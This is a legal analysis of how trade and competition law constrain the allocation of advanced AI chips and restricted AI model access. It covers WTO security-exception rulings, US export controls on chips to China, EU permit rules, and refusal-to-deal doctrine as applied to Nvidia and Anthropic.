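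The United States has long argued that each government may judge for itself whether the security exception applies. It used the exception in 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained that American export licensing was discriminatory, and the other members rejected the complaint. No panel tested the argument in full until *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), in which Ukraine challenged Russian limits on goods crossing Russia by road and rail.

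The panel decided that it could review part of a security claim:

- It determines for itself whether there is a war or an emergency. An emergency means armed conflict, a serious threat of it, or a comparable crisis. Ordinary political or economic disputes are not enough.
- The government defines its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and can't simply relabel a trade interest. The further the situation is from war, the more fully it has to explain those interests.
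- The panel asks only whether the measure could plausibly protect them. It doesn't ask whether a milder measure would have worked.

Russia won, because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 were plainly an emergency and the limits had an obvious connection with it.

The plausibility test is lenient, but a government can fail it. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency that justified stopping a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. It rejected the same defence for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate television service, because that failure had nothing to do with protecting the country from Qatar.

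The United States lost on the first part of the test. In December 2022 panels ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding that a global glut of the metals was not an emergency in international relations. Later that month another panel found that American concerns about Hong Kong, though serious, did not justify making Hong Kong's exporters label their goods as Chinese. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed.

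### Military users, the 50% ratio and the revenue charge

A ban on selling chips to the Chinese army fits the exception easily. The category for goods that supply a military establishment doesn't require an emergency, and it covers indirect supply, so the ban could extend to a company that buys chips for the army.

The United States could also argue that any advanced chip in China might end up helping the Chinese military. That would support a complete ban better than it supports the January 2026 rule, which may allow hundreds of thousands of H200s to go to civilian companies. The rule also ties the permitted number to how many H200s American customers have bought, which is hard to justify if every H200 is a military risk.

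The government's best answer is that its interest is in staying ahead, which is how BIS justified the January rule. A panel would give the government wide discretion to define that interest, and wouldn't ask whether 40% would be better than 50%. But the United States would still have to show that its relations with China were an emergency, and each licence it grants makes that a little harder to show.

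The conditions that protect American orders are even harder to defend on security grounds, because they cover advertising companies as well as weapons laboratories. The Pentagon's need for chips is a security interest, but protecting every American buyer from a delay looks much more like industrial policy, which the panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* warned governments not to relabel as security.

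The revenue charge is the hardest to defend on these grounds, because a chip is just as useful to an army whether or not somebody has paid the 25%. The charge might reduce sales by raising the price, but the government already controls the quantity through licences.

The United States also cannot easily avoid needing the exception. It collects the 25% charge as an import tariff, but it has promised other WTO members not to charge tariffs on semiconductors. It imposed the charge under the same 1962 law as the steel tariffs that the panels rejected. If a panel treated the charge as an export duty despite its form, Article XI would allow it. But Article I requires members to charge the same export duty whatever the destination, and this charge does not apply to chips bound for Japan.

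### China's case and the missing appeal court

China began a WTO case (DS615) against the American chip controls on 12 December 2022. According to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, China relied on the GATT's ban on export restrictions and its rules on equal treatment, publication and fair administration. It also cited agreements on services, investment and intellectual property. It did not cite the GATT's Article XIII, perhaps because it objected mainly to being cut off, not to how a quota was divided.

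An American spokesman responded that the WTO is not the place to discuss national security, in a statement to Reuters carried by PC Gamer's *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions*. USTR lists the case as pending, and its latest entries are February 2023 replies to requests by Taiwan and Russia to join the talks. China apparently never asked for a panel, so no one has ruled on the chip controls.

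China would gain little from a panel's ruling, because the United States could stop it from becoming final by appealing. The Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case and has not had them since 11 December 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*. If the losing country appeals, the ruling therefore never takes effect, and the winner can't get the WTO's permission to retaliate.

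The United States did this to China in 2026. In January, a WTO panel ruled that parts of the American clean energy tax credits discriminated against imports and recommended that the United States withdraw them by October, according to The Business Times' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* (2026). The United States appealed, and the WTO took the ruling off its agenda, as EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026) reports.

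On 24 November 2026, Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, asked the WTO to start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. It was the 102nd such request, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). American officials argue that the Appellate Body invented obligations that members never accepted. Members have discussed making panel rulings final, so that the loser could no longer block them.

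Some WTO members, including China and the EU, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined. If the EU limited chip exports to China, it could therefore face a final ruling, while the United States can avoid one on its own limits.

A complaint can still have some value in negotiations. In 2020 South Korea asked for a panel on Japan's export licensing for chemicals used to make chips (antidumping.vn, *Panels established to review Indian tech tariffs, Colombian duties on fries*). It dropped the case in 2023, when the two governments repaired their relations and Japan eased the controls. The panel never ruled on whether the controls were lawful.

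### Scarce licences in the European Union

European law gives newcomers stronger protection, and they can invoke it in national courts. Article 12 of the EU's 2006 Services Directive applies when scarce natural resources or technical capacity limit the number of permits a member state can grant for a service. The state must choose among applicants through an impartial and public procedure. It can grant permits only for a limited period, and it may not renew them automatically or give the outgoing holder any other advantage.

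The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, enforced this in *Promoimpresa* (2016). Italy had extended existing permits for tourist businesses on beaches and lakesides until the end of 2020 without letting anyone else apply. It argued that the holders needed time to recover their investments. The Court replied that a state may consider holders' expectations when it designs a selection procedure, but only after looking at the individual case. A holder that had invested when it could reasonably expect renewal might deserve protection, but that couldn't justify extending everyone's permit by law.

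In the four-firm example, Article 12 forbids giving A and B all 100 units on the basis that they used them last year. A member state that licensed companies to sell services from a crowded public supercomputer would probably have to choose them through an open competition and hold another when the licences ran out.

A safety cap on compute is different because the machines exist and the government has chosen to limit their use. Article 12 may not apply to that kind of scarcity. The directive still requires clear, public and non-discriminatory criteria, and the Court held in *Trijber and Harmsen* (2015) that a state may not grant permanent permits when it limits their number for reasons of public interest. One applicant in that case wanted to run boat trips in Amsterdam, where existing operators held permits that never expired. A government could therefore favour incumbents for a while under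 a safety cap, but it could not give them permanent licences.

The directive binds member states that regulate services. It doesn't bind BIS, and it doesn't apply to a developer that chooses its own customers, because the developer isn't granting permits. It also doesn't cover the sale of chips, which are goods, and it excludes some services, including transport and telecommunications networks.

The EU's own lawmakers have more freedom to treat companies differently. In 2008 the Court rejected a complaint by the steelmaker Arcelor that the emissions trading system covered steel plants but left out the chemical and aluminium industries, which also emit carbon dioxide. The Court agreed that the industries were comparable, but accepted the difference because the EU was trying out a complicated new system and could introduce it in stages. Including chemicals would have added about 34,000 plants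 to the roughly 10,000 already covered. The non-ferrous metals industry, which includes aluminium, emitted 16 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, against 175 million from steel.

*Arcelor* would help the EU defend a compute cap that began with the ten largest data-centre companies and exempted hundreds of small ones. But the Court required objective reasons for treating companies differently, and expected lawmakers to review the system as they gained experience. It did not decide whether a company inside such a system may receive more because it was there first.

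### Poland, Germany and the single market

The Diffusion Rule put EU member states in different tiers. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2025) compared the rule to the Allied Powers' rationing in the First World War, and noted that Ireland had almost unrestricted access while Poland was capped. On the day the rule was announced, the European Commission objected that it restricted chip sales to some member states and their companies. The Commission complained that the tiers divided a single market in which goods and companies are supposed to move freely.

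A German company with spare H100s could sell them to a Polish company without a customs check, and Germany could not normally forbid the sale. But American law would have treated the delivery as a re-export to a capped country. A Polish company could not have avoided this by building in Frankfurt, because the exemption for allies also depended on where a company had its headquarters. Investors choosing between Warsaw and Berlin would have had a reason to prefer Berlin that was unrelated to either city's electricity, engineers or security.

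BIS could reply that export controls and security do vary among member states. But free movement within the EU also means that chips can enter through the country with the strongest controls and leave through the one with the weakest. That risk is a reason to assess the EU's external border as a whole, whereas BIS split the member states into two groups.

The EU would have had a good case at the WTO, because Article XIII forbids this kind of unequal treatment and Poland is a WTO member in its own right. The United States would have had to explain why its essential security required a cap on a NATO ally that hosts American troops. The EU never had to bring the case, because BIS did not enforce the caps. BIS now requires a licence for every shipment to just five countries, none of which is in the EU.

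## When companies choose the users: competition law

The US Constitution and the WTO agreements restrain governments, so they place few limits on how a company chooses its customers. Competition law does apply to companies, and a company that allocates access can gain from its own decisions in a way that BIS can't. Nvidia owns shares in firms that rent out its chips. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and suggests repairs, so some of the security firms that might want Mythos are also its competitors. Either company could shut out a rival or favour a large customer and cite safety or a shortage as the reason.

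### The American right to choose customers

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by anticompetitive conduct. Simply having a monopoly is legal. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised a private company's right to choose whom it deals with. Creighton and Jacobson (2012) point out that the Court limited this right to companies with no purpose to create or maintain a monopoly, but left out that condition when it revived the rule in 2004.

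That revival came in the US Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications, Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), where a customer of a rival phone company complained that Verizon gave its rivals poor access to its network. The Court had three reasons to be cautious about forcing companies to share. If a company must share the source of its advantage, it and its rivals have less reason to invest. Competitors forced to negotiate might also collude. Finally, judges would have to set prices and quantities, which they do badly. A judge who ordered Anthropic to give a security firm access to Mythos, for instance, would have to decide what the firm paid, how many requests it could send and which safeguards applied.

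The leading exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The company ended the arrangement, then refused to sell tickets to its rival even at the full retail price. Giving up profitable sales suggested that it expected to gain more by weakening the rival. In *Trinko*, the Court placed that case "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and declined to extend it to Verizon, which had never dealt with its rivals voluntarily. Michael Kades, an official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, has argued that *Trinko* is much narrower than defendants claim.

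The federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states recognises another exception, for "essential facilities", which the Supreme Court has never endorsed. In *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc*, Judge Friedland (2026) wrote that the applicant must show that a monopolist controls something competitors need and can't reasonably duplicate, and that the monopolist refused access it could feasibly have granted. AliveCor had made software that used heart-rate data from the Apple Watch to detect irregular heartbeats. Apple stopped sharing that data and introduced a competing feature. AliveCor lost because Apple's own feature didn't use the data either, so the data could hardly be essential to compete. *Antitrust Antidote*, by Wong-Ervin, Sandford and colleagues, calls the court's acceptance of this exception troubling and notes that other courts treat *Aspen Skiing* as the only exception.

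### When competitors share a list

Hovenkamp writes in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* that a company is free to refuse a rival only "so long as this choice is unilateral". If Anthropic turns down a security firm, the firm can still apply to OpenAI. It loses that option if the two developers agree on a common list, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

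Courts hold some joint refusals to deal illegal without examining their effects in detail. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court largely limited that treatment to groups that have market power or control something a competitor needs. Two developers with the only models that are strong at hacking might be such a group.

OpenAI and Anthropic would face less legal risk if they shared a technical standard but chose customers separately. For example, both might require background checks and a separate network, while OpenAI admitted a small firm that Anthropic thought too risky. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Court accepted that private standards can be useful when they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure prevents companies with a stake in the result from biasing it. A committee of the developers' sales managers would not meet those conditions.

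### The European tests

Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted a much larger rival to include it in its home-delivery service. The Court of Justice held that a refusal would be an abuse only if the service was indispensable to the applicant, the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the applicant, and there was no objective justification. The newspaper could reach readers by post or through kiosks instead. The publisher also couldn't rely on the fact that a paper with so few readers couldn't afford its own delivery network. It had to show that a second network would be uneconomic even for a paper with its rival's circulation.

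The Court relaxed this test for some platforms in 2025. Enel, an energy company, had asked Google to make an app for finding electric-car chargers work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) held that a refusal can be abusive even if the app can survive without the platform, as long as the dominant company built the platform for others to use and access would make the app more attractive. The company may refuse if access would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible. Otherwise it must do the necessary work within a reasonable time, for appropriate payment. Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025) describes this as a positive obligation to help other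 developers.

*Bronner*'s strict test still governs facilities that a company built only for itself. Cleary Gottlieb reports that in December 2025 the Court also applied it to fuel depots and pipelines that Lukoil had bought from the Bulgarian state, provided that Lukoil had paid a competitive price and controlled them independently. But Wilson Sonsini notes that the test covers only outright refusals. A dominant company that grants access on discriminatory terms can break the law even if nobody needs the access to survive. In *Platform and infrastructure competition after Android Auto*, Stylianou (2026) thinks the Court may have moved "too far too fast".

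### A security firm without the model

Suppose Anthropic denies Mythos to a security firm whose main competitor has it. In an American court, the firm would first have to prove that Anthropic has a monopoly, which is harder because OpenAI offers its own hacking models to approved users. The firm would also have to explain what Anthropic gains from the refusal. If Anthropic doesn't compete with either firm, it has little reason to harm one of them, and the law on refusing to deal with rivals barely applies.

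Claude Security gives the firm a better argument, but in June 2026 that product ran on Anthropic's public models. Anthropic could therefore answer, as Apple did, that it competes without using what it withholds. That answer would fail if Anthropic put Mythos into Claude Security and kept it from rival products.

A firm that had access and lost it might be able to rely on *Aspen Skiing*. But Anthropic gave Glasswing participants free usage credits, and cutting off a customer who pays nothing saves money. The firm's claim would be stronger if it offered to pay the full commercial price and Anthropic still refused.

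In Europe, the firm would probably fail under *Bronner*. Even if the firm is too small to train a model like Mythos, that doesn't make Mythos indispensable, because the question is whether a developer of Anthropic's size could train one. *Android Auto* is more promising, since the firm would only have to show that Mythos made its service more attractive. Anthropic could argue that it built the restricted version for a small group and never opened it to the market. The firm would reply that Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations and announced plans for many more. The Court hasn't decided whether an AI model counts as the kind of platform covered by *Android Auto*.

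Another example of abuse in Article 102 is treating equivalent customers differently, so that one suffers a competitive disadvantage. This comes closest to the firm's real complaint, that its competitor was given access. The firm would still have to prove that Anthropic was dominant and that the two competitors were alike in the ways that matter for security.

### A cloud company without the chips

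Nvidia's market power is easier to show. But some customers have to wait during a shortage, so a cloud company can't prove much just by showing that it waited while Nvidia supplied a firm Nvidia had invested in.

A case about protein bars shows the difficulty. The makers of David bars bought the only producer of a fat substitute, which then stopped supplying three other food companies. A New York court dismissed their claims in February 2026. As Wong-Ervin and colleagues explain, the companies hadn't alleged that production of the ingredient would fall, and hadn't defined the markets for the finished foods. Sending 10,000 chips to one cloud company instead of another doesn't reduce the number of chips either, so the excluded company would have to show that customers renting compute paid more or had worse choices.

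Prices might provide evidence of the kind that mattered in *Aspen Skiing*. Suppose the outsider offers $30,000 a chip for 10,000 chips, but Nvidia sells them to the investee for $25,000 each, giving up $50 million. If Nvidia owns 10% of the investee, at most about $5 million of that comes back through its shares. An earlier order or a promise to buy for five years might explain the other $45 million. If the investee offered neither, the outsider could argue that Nvidia was paying to weaken an independent cloud company.

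Conditions on supply may be easier to attack than a flat refusal. If Nvidia offers more chips to customers who also buy its networking equipment, the complaint is about tying, which means using power over one product to sell another. *Trinko* gives Nvidia much less protection against such a complaint.

Under *Bronner*, the cloud company would struggle to show that Nvidia's chips are indispensable while AMD and Google offer alternatives, so discrimination is again the better claim in Europe. But EU law lets a supplier favour regular customers when goods are scarce. During the 1973 oil crisis, BP cut supplies to an occasional Dutch customer more sharply than to its regular customers. The European Commission found this to be an abuse, but the Court of Justice overturned that finding in 1978. That ruling would help Nvidia defend a preference based on prior use, but not a preference for a company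 it had invested in that had never bought from it.

### What a government request changes

A company that obeys a valid order has a strong defence, because the essential-facilities test requires that access be feasible. On 26 June, the Commerce Department listed the institutions that could use Mythos 5, and after that Anthropic couldn't lawfully have supplied a German security firm.

A government request gives companies much less protection than an order. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to raise prices argued that federal officials knew and approved. The Supreme Court held that officials can't grant immunity this way without authority from Congress. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the White House as calling participation in its access arrangements "voluntary". If participation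 is voluntary, developers can't easily claim that the government forced them to take part.

A government request may change little for a developer acting alone, because American law already lets it refuse most customers. The legal risk arises when officials ask two developers to exclude the same company. The developers have no agreement if each decides for itself, but if each accepts only on the understanding that the other will too, the excluded company could argue that they made an agreement through the officials. European law is similarly strict about requests. The Court held in *Ladbroke Racing* (1997) that companies escape liability when national law leaves them no choice, but not when it merely encourages them. It is less clear whether a US government order would excuse them in Europe.

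Congress has exempted some cooperation between competitors from antitrust liability. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that serve national defence, if the government sponsors the agreement and the attorney general finds that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. The government does not appear to have published such an agreement for model access. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, originally due to expire in 2025, let competitors exchange information about cyber threats. But it expressly did not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists, so it would not cover a joint decision about who gets Mythos.

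### Cases and inquiries in 2025 and 2026

No court or competition authority appears to have ruled on a refusal of access to a restricted AI model. The closest American lawsuit is about the pace of development. Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on 18 September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). They claim that the companies agreed to slow development, mostly on the day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for coordination and the other companies' leaders publicly agreed. Public approval of an idea is weak evidence of a binding deal, so the plaintiffs will need to show that the companies made a commitment.

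Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver" for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit for agreeing to slow* reports that the administration rejected the idea, but in the remark it quotes, President Trump dismisses the dangers of AI and does not mention antitrust. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal To Slow AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone or asking Congress for an exemption. By the same reasoning, someone could accept a developer's own list of approved users but object to one shared among developers.

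The Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia for years, and the investigation does concern access to chips. Officials have explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered larger allocations to customers that also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a start-up whose technology it licensed, according to Reuters reporting in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. They are also asking whether Nvidia's planned $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face would give it control of an important way of distributing AI models. The department may never bring a case. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens* relays a November report by Semafor of an antitrust investigation of Nvidia. Semafor did not say what that investigation covered, but it may be the same one.

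The Megaspeed and Supermicro investigations are about smuggling, and prosecutors regard Nvidia as a witness, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling*. Even a conviction in either case would not show that Nvidia had treated cloud companies unfairly.

China has used competition law to require a foreign chipmaker to supply Chinese customers. In 2020 it approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox on condition that Nvidia keep selling to Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the antimonopoly law, but gave few details. American export controls had by then barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, and complying with them may have put Nvidia in breach of the 2020 condition.

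The closest proceedings in Europe concern access to customers rather than to chips or models. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp, and the European Commission opened its own investigation the same month.

### Proving that safety was the reason

An American developer that refuses an applicant on its own may never have to prove that the refusal was necessary, because a court that finds no duty to deal doesn't need to examine the developer's reasons. Developers with a joint list would probably have to defend it. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered the National Society of Professional Engineers' rule against competitive bidding. The society said such bidding would lead to cheap and unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Developers would have a stronger argument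 if they said a particular applicant was likely to leak the model, though American courts mainly count benefits to competition and might give even that argument little weight.

A dominant company in Europe needs a reason for refusing access that is consistent with its own records. According to Arnold & Porter (2025), Google first told Enel that it supported only media and messaging apps. When Enel insisted, Google cited security and the cost of building a new template, then published one in October 2020. The Italian appeal court later upheld the decision against Google, according to Conventus Law. A developer would be more convincing if it had recorded the risk before the applicant complained and could cite specific evidence, such as shared passwords or a failed inspection.

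Anthropic would also have to show that a milder restriction wouldn't work. It has said it intends to offer Mythos-class capabilities to many more organisations for specific defensive tasks, through its Cyber Verification Program. If this limited access is safe for a firm Anthropic only partly trusts, it would be hard for Anthropic to justify refusing the firm altogether.

An auditor could check whether a developer applies its rules evenly by comparing admission rates among all the applicants that passed its security requirements. Suppose 60 security firms passed, and the developer admitted 18 of the 20 that already bought its other products (90%) but only 10 of the 40 that didn't (25%). The existing customers might have more important systems to protect, but the developer would have to show that from the application files. The auditor could also remove the firms' names from the files and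 ask outside experts to decide the same applications again.

A chip maker that cites a shortage as its reason for not supplying a customer should be able to produce its order book. Otter Tail, a power company, refused to supply towns that wanted to run their own electricity systems, saying it needed its lines for its own customers. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1973 after finding no engineering obstacle, according to the US Department of Justice. Nvidia's shortages are real, but the order of its deliveries can still be suspicious. If a company it had invested in ordered chips in June and got them before an outsider that ordered in March, Nvidia would need a reason, such as the outsider's data centre having no electricity yet. It would then have to show that it also made companies it had invested in wait when their data centres weren't ready.
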